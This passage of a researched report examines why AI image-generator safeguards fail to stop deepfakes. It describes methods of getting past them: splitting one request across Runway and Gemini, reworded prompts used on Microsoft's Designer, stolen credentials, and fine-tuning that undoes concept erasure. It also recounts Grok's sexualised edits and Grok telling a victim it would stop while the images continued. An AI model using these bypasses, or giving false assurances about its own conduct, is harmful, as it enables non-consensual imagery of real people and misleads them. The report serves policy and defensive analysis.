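*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests that the Brennan Center ran in 2026. The testers asked Runway, which makes AI image and video tools, for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots. Runway drew the scene with ordinary mail instead of ballots. The testers then uploaded the picture to Gemini and asked it to add the ballots, and it did.

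Runway's filter worked in the sense that the picture it let through showed no crime. Gemini received a nearly finished scene and a small request about some envelopes. Neither company could see what the user had asked of the other, so Google had no record that another service had already declined to draw ballots. Splitting the work between services also hides patterns that a company might use to suspend an account. It can also produce a picture that breaks none of the services' rules, in which case the user has not, strictly speaking, bypassed anything.

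But Gemini had the complete image at the end, so an output check for ballot tampering could have stopped it, however the image was made. Gemini refused outright when Pearl asked it in writing for a lifelike scene of ballot fraud. The two requests differed, and perhaps the dates did too, so the comparison is loose, but it fits a filter that gives more weight to the request than to the result. Google may also have allowed the edit knowingly, because its policy is mainly about using pictures to deceive.

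Ahmed concludes that "a substitution anyone can reverse is not much of a barrier" and that an outright refusal may sometimes be better. A refusal would have left the testers without a convincing scene to build on, though they could still have started with an ordinary photograph of someone handling mail. Cartoons have the same weakness because turning a drawing into a photograph is a routine edit, and ChatGPT did it for Pearl.

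OpenAI and Google both use SynthID provenance labels, so each could in principle recognise an upload made by the other's generator and check it more strictly. But the label wouldn't show what the user originally asked for, and designers who routinely move pictures between tools would face extra refusals.

### When no generator sees the final picture

Compositing means joining parts of several pictures in ordinary editing software. If a user generates an image of an empty courtroom with an AI service and then adds Senator Wrenfield from a news photograph, the service's output check covers only the courtroom image and correctly approves it. The finished fake exists only on the user's computer. Combining pictures this way is far older than AI. In the 1860s, a printmaker put Abraham Lincoln's head on an engraving of another politician's body.

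Editing software can also contain filters. Adobe's Photoshop has included a banknote check since 2003 and will not open scans of some notes. This works because there are few designs to recognise and almost nobody needs to edit one, whereas there are countless faces and many people have reason to edit them. Hosted filters can still take away the easy method, in which typing one sentence replaces the skill of cutting out a figure and matching the light.

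Many recent fakes are photographs with one detail changed. *Shameless Scammers Are Cashing in by Posting Fake, AI-Altered Paparazzi Shots* (Harrison Dupré, November 2026) describes accounts on X that posted altered pictures of celebrities with invented stories. The accounts were verified, so they could earn money from posts that spread widely. One account showed the singer Miley Cyrus looking dangerously thin and blamed a divorce. A week later it posted pictures of her several sizes larger, including a photograph of the writer Lena Dunham with Cyrus's face added. Another fake replaced the water bottle in a singer's hand with a cigarette.

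Harrison Dupré says the pictures are convincing because so much of the original survives. The street, the clothes and the light are real. An output check would find a famous person walking along a pavement, which most services now allow, and neither a cigarette nor a change in weight is forbidden content. The deception comes from the changes made to the original photograph and from a caption that the editing tool never receives.

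Harrison Dupré doesn't name the tools that made the pictures, which may have come from a hosted service whose filters missed them, an open model with no filters, or manual editing. If a hosted service made the pictures, they probably broke its rules. OpenAI's ban on using a person's likeness without consent in ways that confuse people about what is real would cover them. Some of the pictures showed celebrities' children, including a 14-year-old with a cigarette.

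These fakes are unusually easy to expose because the original photographs are public. Harrison Dupré found them in photo agencies' archives and on news sites, in one case with a reverse-image search. A hosted image editor could run a similar search on each upload and apply stricter rules to press photographs of real people. Those rules would also restrict newspapers' picture desks and fans making birthday posts, and they would not protect private people whose photographs had never appeared in an archive.

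## Do filters matter once a model can be downloaded?

Filters on hosted services still seem to matter, because running a model at home takes more effort than typing a request into an app. A filter that comes with a downloaded model matters much less, because the user can turn it off. The user can also train the model to produce a face or character that its developer left out.

### A filter the user can leave out

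The weights of an image generator are a large file of numbers, which a separate program loads and uses to turn a request into a picture. A filter supplied with open weights is part of that program, typically a small model that examines the finished picture. The generator works without the filter, so anyone running it on their own computer can leave the filter out.

Stability AI released the first version of Stable Diffusion in August 2022 with a licence, a user agreement and a filter for sexual images. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that these measures did not substantially hinder misuse. The company couldn't enforce its terms on people it couldn't monitor, and users could easily switch the filter off. The filter also covered only sexual content, so it would not have blocked a fake photograph of a senator at a rally.

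Few people who build models for forbidden uses keep such a filter. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, collected 23,947 image models whose makers advertised them for uses that at least one of seven large hosting sites prohibits or restricts. Most were adapters, but 1,141 were complete models, and only 45 of those included the standard safety filter. Eight of the 45 came with instructions for disabling it. These makers have the least reason to keep a filter, so the figures don't show how often ordinary users do.

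### What an adapter stores

Fine-tuning a whole model means adjusting all its parameters, which takes a lot of memory. Training an adapter takes much less, because the original model can already draw skin, hair, cloth and light, and can show a face from different angles. To make it draw Senator Wrenfield, the adapter needs to store only the details that distinguish her from other people.

Most of a generator's parameters sit in large tables. A table W with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns holds 1,048,576 numbers. The adapter leaves W alone and adds a change, which it builds by multiplying two thin tables:

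new table = W + B × A

B has 1,024 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 1,024 columns. Their product is the same size as W, but the adapter stores only 2 × 1,024 × 8 = 16,384 numbers, about 1.6% as many as W. The change has rank 8, so each of its rows is a mixture of the same eight patterns, which limits how much the adapter can alter. A small change is often enough to add one face or drawing style to a model that can already draw.

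People can adapt a downloaded model on a home computer by training only a small set of numbers, then share the result as a small file for others to add to their own copies. A developer can't easily block this without also blocking illustrators who want an invented character to look the same on every page of a picture book.

Adapters also weaken prompt checks on websites that let customers load them. An adapter often responds to a word or phrase its maker chose during training. Of the models Wang and colleagues collected, 77% came with such words, many of which had little to do with what the model drew, so a check that looks for a person's name could easily find nothing.

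### Counting models of real people

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) of the Oxford Internet Institute used records from Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, to measure how many models of identifiable people anyone could download. Uploaders tag their own models, and an initial check showed that almost all those tagged "Celebrity" were for making realistic pictures of an identifiable person, usually named in the model's title.

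Between Civitai's launch in November 2022 and the end of 2024, uploaders posted 34,439 models with that tag. Users downloaded them 14.9 million times, or about 430 times each on average. Four-fifths were tagged as adapters.

Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted a woman, one depicted a man and two depicted mixed groups. Forty-six depicted people known from film and television, 25 from music, 14 from adult entertainment and 13 from the internet. The researchers then read the names and descriptions of 15,349 models from two popular families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and on Hugging Face, a larger site that hosts all kinds of AI models. About 2,080 were made to depict identifiable people, and 96% of those people were women. Not everyone depicted was famous, and one person with a "Celebrity" model had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

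Download counts don't show how many pictures people made, however, since one person may download a hundred models and use none, while another makes thousands of pictures with one. For ethical reasons the researchers generated no images, so they couldn't judge how good the likenesses were. They also depended on uploaders' tags and saw only public models. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy" and far fewer had an explicit one, but Civitai's ban on sexual pictures of real people gave uploaders a reason to avoid such tags.

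The study's summary says the models violated the hosting sites' terms. Its closer reading of the rules supports this for Hugging Face, which banned content published without the consent of the people shown. But Civitai's rules at the time mainly covered the pictures displayed on the site, so a model with acceptable sample pictures complied, whatever users made with it after downloading it.

A fairly small group did most of the uploading. About 2,800 accounts had posted "Celebrity" models. Half had posted only one, while the other half averaged more than 23 each, and one account had posted 975. Hawkins and colleagues suggested that hosting sites could ban the most active uploaders and ask for evidence of consent before accepting a model of a real person.

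### The payment companies step in

Civitai went further in 2025, under pressure from its card payment processors. In April it stopped users from earning money from content showing real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. In May it banned models of real people, also citing new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. By July another site, Tensor.Art, was restricting models of celebrities because of pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

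Payment companies can put pressure on hosting sites in a way a model's developer can't, because the sites need to take payments. This pressure doesn't affect someone running a model at home. The resulting restrictions are also broad. Tensor.Art's covered any depiction of a real celebrity, so it would have blocked an adapter for harmless caricatures too.

Civitai gave uploaders a short time before it removed the banned models, and users copied them in that time. They re-uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face in an organised effort, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is about a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted, though people may have moved others to places nobody has searched. Kamachee and colleagues noted that some of the copies stayed on Hugging Face for nearly five months despite repeated requests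 to remove them.

Wang and colleagues later looked for such copies on eight sites, including an archive that lists models from other sites and publishes no content rules. By May 2026, the archive listed 8,318 of the models in their collection. Civitai had already removed 997 of those (12%), but people could still download them.

Of the collection's models created in April 2025, 62% were on the archive, and 79% of those had arrived on April 24, the day after Civitai's first round of changes. Wang and colleagues suggest that the new rules influenced where makers put their models. It seems at least as likely that a few people copied the models in bulk, because every model the study found on the archive was a copy from another site. The number of new models of this kind on Civitai barely fell, from 451 in April to 446 in May. The April surge came before the ban on models of real people, so it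 can't show what that ban did.

Wang and colleagues classed only 935 models across all eight sites as being for the likeness of real people, while Hawkins and colleagues counted 34,439 on Civitai alone at the end of 2024. A large part of this apparent drop may come from the method, since Wang and colleagues searched for 99 telltale keywords and Hawkins and colleagues took everything with a particular tag.

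Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, examined a board on 4chan, an anonymous discussion site, where people request and post sexual fakes. Almost all the sexual models that users linked to there came from a single archive. The original hosts had deleted, at least once, 63% of the models that users linked to through this archive, but people could still download them. Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, counted mentions of models, adapters and related resources on another 4chan board. Mentions rose briefly in July and August 2025, which they think may reflect activity moving from Civitai. Their data begin on June 9, after the ban, so they cannot compare these counts with those from before it.

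The ban probably made models of real people harder to find by chance, but people who knew where to look could still get them. Hugging Face could do more, because it stores many of the archive's files. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of those files to only 424 Hugging Face accounts. Most of the collections holding these files had a blank description or none, which makes them hard to notice on a site that relies heavily on user reports.

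Models of characters and brands are far more common in the same collection. Wang and colleagues' classifier labeled 9,065 of the models, or 38%, as intended for infringing intellectual property, mostly by drawing other people's characters. It used the models' descriptions, which aren't enough to determine whether a fan's adapter breaks the law. All seven sites with published rules restrict infringement, but the 2025 campaign by payment companies focused on pornography and real people.

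### Leaving pictures out of the training data

Developers can also try to build the protection into the model, where users have no separate filter to remove, for example by leaving certain pictures out of the training data. The best evidence that leaving pictures out changes what people do with an open model comes from three generations of Stable Diffusion. That evidence concerns sexual images, which are easier to count than likenesses.

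Stability AI trained the first generation of Stable Diffusion on web pictures with little filtering. It removed adult content from the training data for the second, released in November 2022. The July 2023 technical report on the third, SDXL, gives no details about adult material. On Civitai, Kamachee and colleagues found 37,075 modified versions of the first generation that carried an adult tag, 186 of the second and 19,015 of SDXL.

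The difference is enormous, but filtering may not explain all of it. The two model generations differed in design, and users complained that the second was also poor at drawing celebrities and imitating artists. People who disliked it could keep using the first. The numbers therefore show that filtering made the second generation unattractive for making sexual images, but they don't show whether people made fewer of these images overall.

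Filtering training data can also fail to prevent sexual output. Alibaba reported, in a single sentence, that it had filtered sexual material from the training data of an open video model, but the model became one of the most widely used for sexual video. Kamachee and colleagues asked Alibaba for details and got no reply, so outsiders can't tell whether the filter missed too much or users trained the model on sexual material afterwards. None of the developers of ten popular open video models reported testing whether fine-tuning would bring back unwanted abilities.

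Koltermann (2026), in *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, describes a study led by Ana-Maria Cretu of the German information security research centre CISPA. The study's general conclusion is that leaving a subject out of the training data makes it harder to generate, but not hard enough to stop a determined user. Filtering also changes how the model draws related subjects.

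Filtering is an especially weak protection for likeness because a model can learn a person's face later even if it was trained on no pictures of them. Most private people probably have few pictures in the training data, or none. The model learns about faces in general from everyone else, and an adapter or a single uploaded photograph supplies the particular person's features. The same applies to characters. CommonCanvas, the model trained only on openly licensed photographs, still drew a recognisable Spider-Man.

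### Erasing what a model has learned

Concept erasure starts with a finished model and changes its parameters so that it no longer draws a chosen subject. Many methods build on the steering that He and colleagues used against characters, in which the generator moves away from an unwanted description at each step. Erasure trains the model to do this permanently. In a common version, the developer first asks the original model for two predictions of the noise to remove, one with the subject's name and one with no text. The training target is then

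target = no text − λ × (named − no text)

The part in brackets is what the name adds to the picture. Subtracting it, scaled by a strength λ that the developer chooses, gives a prediction that points away from the subject. The developer trains the edited model to make this prediction whenever it receives the name. The change is in the weights, so users have no separate filter to delete.

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, tested whether erasure lasts. They used seven methods to erase guns from older Stable Diffusion models and then fine-tuned each model on a few pictures of a dog, as a user with no interest in guns might do. For five of the methods, the table shows the share of attempts that still produced a gun before and after this training. The harder test uses an automated search for prompts that bring the erased subject back.

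| Erasure method | Basic test, before → after | Harder test, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% → 24% | 20% → 51% |
| UCE | 8% → 10% | 36% → 48% |
| Co-Erasing | 0% → 14% | 10% → 48% |
| ResAlign | 4% → 8% | 36% → 56% |
| SHACE | 0% → 6% | 10% → 16% |

Even before any fine-tuning, the other two methods let more than a fifth of attempts through in the basic test. On a third test, which also searches for prompts, however, ESD's failure rate fell from 47% to 24% after the same fine-tuning. SHACE, Li and colleagues' own method, did best in tests that they designed.

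Erasure can wear off because it mostly suppresses a subject without removing everything the model learned about it. Li and colleagues studied attention heads, small units that connect words to parts of the picture, among other things. Fine-tuning an ordinary model barely changed some heads, but fine-tuning an erased model moved those same heads back towards their original behaviour. Any part of the erasure stored in them therefore tended to disappear, even though the model had not been fine-tuned on guns.

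SHACE leaves 30 of these heads untouched during erasure, so it has to change other parts of the model. When Li and colleagues removed only this restriction, the failure rate in the basic test rose from 0% to 34% after the dog pictures, compared with 6% for the full method. This supports their explanation, at least for these models, which date from 2022. Their tests covered guns, nudity and Van Gogh's painting style, but no living person's face.

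Someone who wants an erased character back can train an adapter on pictures of that character. This deliberate relearning is a harder test than training on a few dog pictures, and Li and colleagues say that neither SHACE nor similar methods offer a general guarantee against it. Kamachee and colleagues describe a 2025 method that withstood up to 2,500 steps of training on sexual images while still letting the model learn harmless subjects. That slows relearning, but a patient user can train for longer. Erasure should last better on a hosted service, where users can't change the weights, although it still has to withstand reworded requests.

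### Does the extra effort stop anyone?

Kamachee and colleagues argue that obstacles reduce harm even when they can't prevent it. They reject what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, that a refusal from ChatGPT is pointless if anyone can remove a downloaded model's filter and reverse the erasure. Whether obstacles do reduce harm depends on how many people give up when they meet one.

On their 4chan board, Cui and colleagues found 16,876 requests for other people to make sexual fakes over 41 days in early 2026, even though the open models were free and some threads linked to guides and ready-made adapters. The researchers could match a picture to only 22.6% of the requests. Just 61 named accounts posted about a fifth of all the fakes. On the other board, Medeiros and colleagues found replies with a picture to only 62 of 17,702 requests, or 0.4%.

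The two rates differ so much partly because the studies used different methods. Cui and colleagues compared faces in the pictures, while Medeiros and colleagues relied only on the text and structure of replies. Both probably missed some answers. People whose requests went unanswered may also have gone to one of the commercial websites that make such pictures from an uploaded photograph. Still, many people on these boards evidently wanted pictures they couldn't easily make themselves, or didn't want to make the effort to.

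Some people pay others to make adapters for them, which suggests that not everyone finds the work trivial. Wang and colleagues found a group of 668 linked models whose makers offered custom adapters, with a price list of 649 characters and art styles and a record of 914 completed commissions. Most customers wanted pornography or other people's characters.

In late December 2025, users of Grok's photo-editing feature made up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour, according to figures that Kamachee and colleagues cite. Open models that could do the same had been available for years. At that peak rate, Grok's users would have matched the 24,105 sexual fakes that Cui and colleagues found on their board in 41 days in just over three hours. The comparison is rough, because people also post such pictures elsewhere and "sexualised" covers milder images than Cui and colleagues counted. But the size of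 the gap suggests that many people who would never set up a model will make these images if an app lets them.

The obstacle is getting smaller, however. Medeiros and colleagues followed 172 named users who posted fakes and found that 71 had started in another role, mostly by joining the discussion. Before posting their first picture, 40 of those 71 had exchanged messages with someone who taught others. Once a skilled person has made an adapter for a famous person, hundreds of others can also use it. For a private person, newer open tools need only one photograph to make a fake.

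People can also use some open models without downloading them. Wang and colleagues matched 3,930 of the models in their collection to two companies that run models for customers over the internet. These companies control the computers, so they could add an output check that customers can't remove. But a company may choose not to, as with StarryAI, the unfiltered service that Greene and colleagues tested.

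Nearly all this evidence comes from people who want sexual images, and some of them are unusually persistent. Someone who wants a joke picture of a senator, or a cartoon character on a birthday card, is probably more likely to give up after a refusal. None of these studies followed people after a hosted service refused them, so they can't show how many went on to run a model themselves.

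## What do recorded incidents show?

In the largest recorded incident, when Grok made large numbers of sexualised image edits in the winter of 2025–26, most users didn't have to evade filters because the service complied with plain requests. In two earlier cases, both involving Microsoft, people did work around filters. For most other fakes, nobody has publicly identified the tool, so it's unclear how often they come from evaded filters, loose rules or downloaded models.

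### Taylor Swift and Storm-2139

In late January 2024, sexual AI images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X. One post drew more than 45 million views before X suspended the account, and X then blocked searches for her name for a few days. 404 Media traced the images to a Telegram group whose members used Designer, Microsoft's free image generator. Designer blocked obvious requests for sexual pictures of celebrities, but according to 404 Media, members got around this by altering names slightly and describing scenes without sexual terms. Filters that check only the wording of a prompt are usually vulnerable to such changes.

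Microsoft, however, said it could not reproduce the explicit images and had found no evidence so far that anyone had bypassed its filters, but it still tightened its prompt check. Failing to reproduce an image is weak evidence that the filters held, because the same prompt can give a different result each time. Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, then told US senators that he had warned the company in December 2023 about a way past DALL·E 3's safeguards. OpenAI replied that the technique did not get past its safety systems. Even in this most famous case of an evaded filter, outsiders had no logs to check the companies' accounts against.

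In December 2024, Microsoft used its own records to sue ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia, part of a network it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft, they collected customers' access credentials that had been left exposed online, used them to enter accounts with its AI services, and resold that access with instructions for making forbidden pictures, including sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft also alleged that the group's software tried to stop the service from rewriting prompts, a safeguard that could have removed a celebrity's name.

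Stolen access also defeats account suspension, a safeguard that otherwise works after the fact. Suspending an account for making such pictures cuts off the customer whose credentials were stolen, and the thief moves on to another account. Microsoft therefore pursued the group itself, winning a court order to seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025 it named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and withheld the names of two more in the United States to protect possible criminal investigations. These are Microsoft's allegations, and the company did not announce how many images the group's customers had made.

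### Grok's public edits

In the winter of 2025–26, anyone on X could reply to a stranger's photograph, tag Grok's account and ask for a change, and Grok would post the altered picture in public. A new editing feature had made this possible with a short written request, according to an AFP report on SpaceDaily. Interest surged on December 31, 2025, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In a New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million pictures from Grok's account between that day and January 8, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

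Many Grok users wanted pictures of women in less clothing. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), published on January 5 by AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms, was the first systematic look at the pictures. Bouchaud collected 50,000 posts mentioning Grok and 20,000 pictures Grok had made between December 25 and January 1, without selecting for content. A Google vision model sorted the pictures, and Bouchaud checked 100 by hand. People in minimal clothing, such as underwear or bikinis, appeared in 53% of the pictures, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. About 2% of the pictures showed someone who seemed to be 18 or younger.

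The requests were direct, with common words including "remove", "bikini" and "clothing". Bouchaud took the openness of requests for extremist imagery as a sign that xAI was doing too little to filter prompts. X later said it had always had "zero tolerance" for non-consensual nudity and unwanted sexual content. If so, many of these pictures count as bypasses because they broke X's own rules, though users needed no skill to get them.

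Only 6% of the Grok pictures showed public figures, though these included more than 350 people, about a third of them politicians. A likeness filter based on a list of famous faces would therefore have left most of the people pictured unprotected, while a ban on undressing anyone in an uploaded photograph would have protected them all.

### How large was the wave?

Four teams tried to measure it, and each counted something different.

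| Source | Period | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | December 25 to January 1 | People in minimal clothing, in 20,000 pictures | 53% |
| Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher | 24 hours in early January | Pictures classed as sexually suggestive or "nudifying" | About 6,700 an hour |
| Conger and colleagues | December 31 to January 8 | Sexualised pictures of women, estimated from 525,000 pictures | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
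| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 11 days from December 29 | Sexualised pictures of men, women or children, in a sample of 20,000 | 65%, or about 3 million |

Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported Oh's count. The last two estimates average about 8,300 and 11,400 pictures an hour over their periods. The estimates differ partly because their definitions differ. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the Center counted photorealistic pictures of people in sexual positions, angles or situations, as well as pictures of anyone in underwear or swimwear. The Times counted only pictures of women and described its figure as conservative.

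An AI tool flagged 12,995 of the Center's 20,000 random pictures as sexualized, according to a table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, and the Center scaled this up to the 4.6 million pictures Grok made in the period. With a sample that large, chance could move the total by only about 30,000 either way. The estimate for children is less precise because it rests on 101 pictures. The Center scaled these up to about 23,000, but chance alone would allow anything from about 19,000 to 28,000. Mistakes by the AI tool, particularly in guessing ages, could matter more than chance in both estimates.

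None of the four numbers is a count of non-consensual pictures. The Center didn't examine the requests, so its total includes pictures that Grok made from text alone, possibly of invented people, and pictures that people requested of themselves. According to Baldocchi's *Defective by Design*, the AI detection company Copyleaks believes the trend began with adult performers who used Grok on their own photographs. Bouchaud's data suggest that many requests did target other people. In those data, 95% of the posts mentioning Grok were replies, and in 97.5% of cases the person who tagged Grok in a reply hadn't written the original post. But those figures include people who only asked Grok a question, so they don't show what share of the pictures were non-consensual.

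### The January pledges

X first responded on January 8 by limiting Grok's image creation on X to paying users, which cut the number of pictures sharply. Those users could still undress people, and the website version stayed free, as Futurism noted. Victims and lawmakers called the step "insulting" and "not effective" (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation*). On January 6, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, had announced record engagement on the platform without mentioning the pictures.

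Then, on January 14, X announced that no one could ask Grok's X account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis anymore. It said it would also use people's locations to block such pictures in places where they are illegal, which is known as geo-blocking.

AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reported that the share of Grok's pictures on X showing people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to under 10% by January 13 and 14. The drop came before or just as X announced the new rule, so xAI had probably already changed its filters. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis on X but would still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Baldocchi reported that the Associated Press could still produce non-consensual pictures with a free X account in California.

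X had cleaned up its public feed, but Grok's separate app and website had no such limit. AI Forensics found that they would make pictures far more explicit than those Grok made on X, including full nudity. On January 19 it was still finding sexual material that seemed to show minors, and it passed these cases to French authorities. *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) described a mid-January analysis in which the overwhelming majority of the Grok content examined showed nudity or sexual activity. The analysis doesn't establish how much of that content showed real people, because xAI allowed sexual pictures of invented adults. Musk has said that Grok should permit "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans".

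That rule is hard to enforce because a filter usually can't distinguish an invented adult from a real private person. xAI took on a harder filtering problem than its rivals when it chose to permit a category of picture that they mostly refuse.

### What reporters found afterwards

Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes the most careful test of the new limits. Nine reporters sent Grok fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked it to put the people in sexualised or humiliating poses. The reporters had all agreed to take part, but they told Grok that the subjects had not consented, which normally can't be determined from a picture.

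Grok complied with requests for sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts between January 14 and 16, according to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. In 31 of the 45, the reporters had warned that the subject was especially vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they meant to use the picture to degrade the person. In a second round on January 27 and 28, Grok complied in 29 of 43. The rate fell from 82% to 67%, but chance would produce a gap that large roughly one time in ten, and Reuters couldn't tell whether xAI had changed anything. Grok called the request inappropriate in only seven of the refusals. In other cases it gave a generic error, did not answer or drew somebody else.

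The reporters gave the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused every one. Because the reporters asked openly, the comparison doesn't show how the three would respond to someone who kept rewording their requests. The reporters also didn't ask for nudity or sexual acts, so the results don't cover the pictures that US criminal law focuses on most.

xAI seems to have fixed the cases that drew the most attention first. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) found that the new safeguards stopped some of the more obvious requests but not more inventive ones. By spring, the reports describe users evading filters more often than simply asking. NBC News found dozens of sexualised pictures of real people that users had posted on X in the previous month, and users were sharing ways around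 the safeguards, according to NewsX. X replied in April that it prohibited users from making non-consensual explicit deepfakes and from undressing real people with its tools.

In June, WIRED reviewed hundreds of public links to pictures and videos on Grok's website and found that dozens led to sexualised material, including images of celebrities and a member of Congress made without their consent. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, users often described what they wanted indirectly instead of using explicit terms. The site keeps creations private by default, so WIRED could see only a small and possibly unusual part of what people were making. It also hides creation dates, so some of the material may have been older than the latest safeguards. xAI and X did not answer WIRED's questions, but the material disappeared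 soon afterwards.

WIRED also tried problematic prompts on other services. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Anthropic's Claude blocked them, while Gemini refused one but made a picture of a celebrity for another. Meta AI refused even though Meta's filters were among the loosest in the 2025 test of well-known people at a protest. A company can allow almost any ordinary picture of a politician and still reliably refuse sexual ones, so how strict a service is about one kind of picture is a poor guide to how strict it is about another.

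The evidence suggests that xAI improved the image tool's safeguards as well as restricting access to it, although Social Media Today concluded from WIRED's findings that it had mostly restricted access. AI Forensics measured a fall in the share of such pictures on X, which a paywall alone doesn't easily explain. Researchers told WIRED that filters added since January seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people, and users on Reddit and deepfake forums were complaining about the tighter limits. But xAI published no figures, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the safeguards had improved.

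### Regulators and courts

Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines blocked Grok in January and lifted the blocks after X announced its changes. The European Commission opened an investigation into X on January 26. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), was still reporting on its own Grok investigation on October 14, nine months after opening it. Ofcom could impose large fines under the Online Safety Act if it finds that the company failed to police its tools.

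Canada's Privacy Commissioner found that xAI broke the country's privacy law by launching the tool without suitable safeguards. xAI told the Commissioner that it had since made technical changes to stop users from altering clothing in photographs and had added checks for such material on social media. The Commissioner replied that the companies had not yet shown that these safeguards worked. That puts the burden of proof on the company, which has logs that outsiders lack.

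In the United States, attorneys general from 31 states, three territories and the District of Columbia wrote to xAI, and California's attorney general ordered it to stop producing non-consensual explicit images. Existing federal law mostly targets the people who use these tools. The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes publishing such images a crime and required platforms to have a removal procedure by May 2026, but it gives victims no damages. In January, the Senate unanimously passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims recover $150,000 to $250,000 from individuals who knowingly make or share the images but would still not make a company liable for a missing filter.

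Ashley St. Clair, a political commentator who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in New York on January 15, alleging that Grok made sexual images of her, including one based on a picture of her as a child. She is trying to establish xAI's liability through product law. According to Landers, Cuevas and Craig of PBS, she told CBS that Grok had confirmed she didn't consent and promised to stop, then kept making the images. The promise came from the chat model and evidently had no effect on the part of the system that made the pictures.

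American law generally protects platforms from claims over what their users post. St. Clair argues, as Baldocchi explains, that Grok itself is a defective product. She would have to show that xAI's design was not reasonably safe and was a substantial cause of her injury, and a jury would weigh the product's usefulness against its risks. Her claim could be helped by the fact that rival services refused the same requests, which suggests that a safer design was available at little cost. xAI could answer that its looser rules serve adults who want legal material, though that is a weaker justification for editing photographs of real people.

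xAI responded by suing St. Clair in Texas, arguing that X's terms of service required her to bring any case there. In August it was asking the Texas court to let that suit continue, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*. A group of women filed a separate proposed class action in California on January 23. The judge let them keep their names secret in July, accepting that their fear of retaliation was reasonable (Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*), and on September 28 refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Neither of those rulings decided whether Grok was defective. SpaceX, which had merged with xAI, told investors in May that it had set aside $530 million for legal liabilities connected with Grok.

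### Autumn 2026

The fakes that drew attention in the autumn were mostly milder, and harder to trace. In October an Instagram account with about a million followers posted a fake picture of the actor Mia Goth in a T-shirt that mocked her former partner, days after news broke that she had filed for divorce. The account described itself as a fan page but carried a verification badge, and several outlets reported the picture as a genuine post, according to The News International's *Mia Goth’s rep address viral 'my ex is my biggest fan' image* (2026). The A.V. Club's *Mia Goth would like to know why Instagram allows AI Mia Goth* reported that the picture drew a couple of hundred thousand likes.

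Goth isn't on Instagram. *Mia Goth Calls Out Instagram for Allowing AI Images of Her* (Bryant, 2026) describes her complaint to the platform, which was about the account that spread the picture. None of these reports identifies the tool that made it. Identifying the tool would not necessarily reveal a failed filter, because several major services allow pictures of a famous adult in a T-shirt with a joke on it. People were misled mostly by the account's name, its badge and the timing, much as false captions helped the altered paparazzi photographs on X to mislead people.

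Candidates were targets too, and in those cases the maker is often known even if the tool isn't. OECD's *AI Deepfakes Used to Mislead Voters in 2026 US Midterm Campaigns* covers realistic videos that the National Republican Senatorial Committee, among others, used against opponents. Knowing that the committee used the videos doesn't establish whether a hosted service made them or, if so, whether its rules prohibited them.

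### What the incident databases record

Two public collections gather cases like these. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that groups news articles about harm from AI into entries. An AI system writes each entry's summary and the reasons for including it. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, relies on people to submit reports. Its editors link reports about the same event and record who allegedly developed the system, who used it and whom it harmed.

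The OECD's incident records and the AI Incident Database are useful for finding cases, but neither was designed to explain why a filter failed. The OECD's entry on the midterm videos has labels for the industry, the type of harm, the people affected and the task the AI performed. It has no labels for the name or version of the tool, the request, the service's rules that day or whether any filter acted. The AI Incident Database has a field for the developer, but editors can enter a name only if someone has reported it, and for many deepfakes they have to record the developer as unknown.

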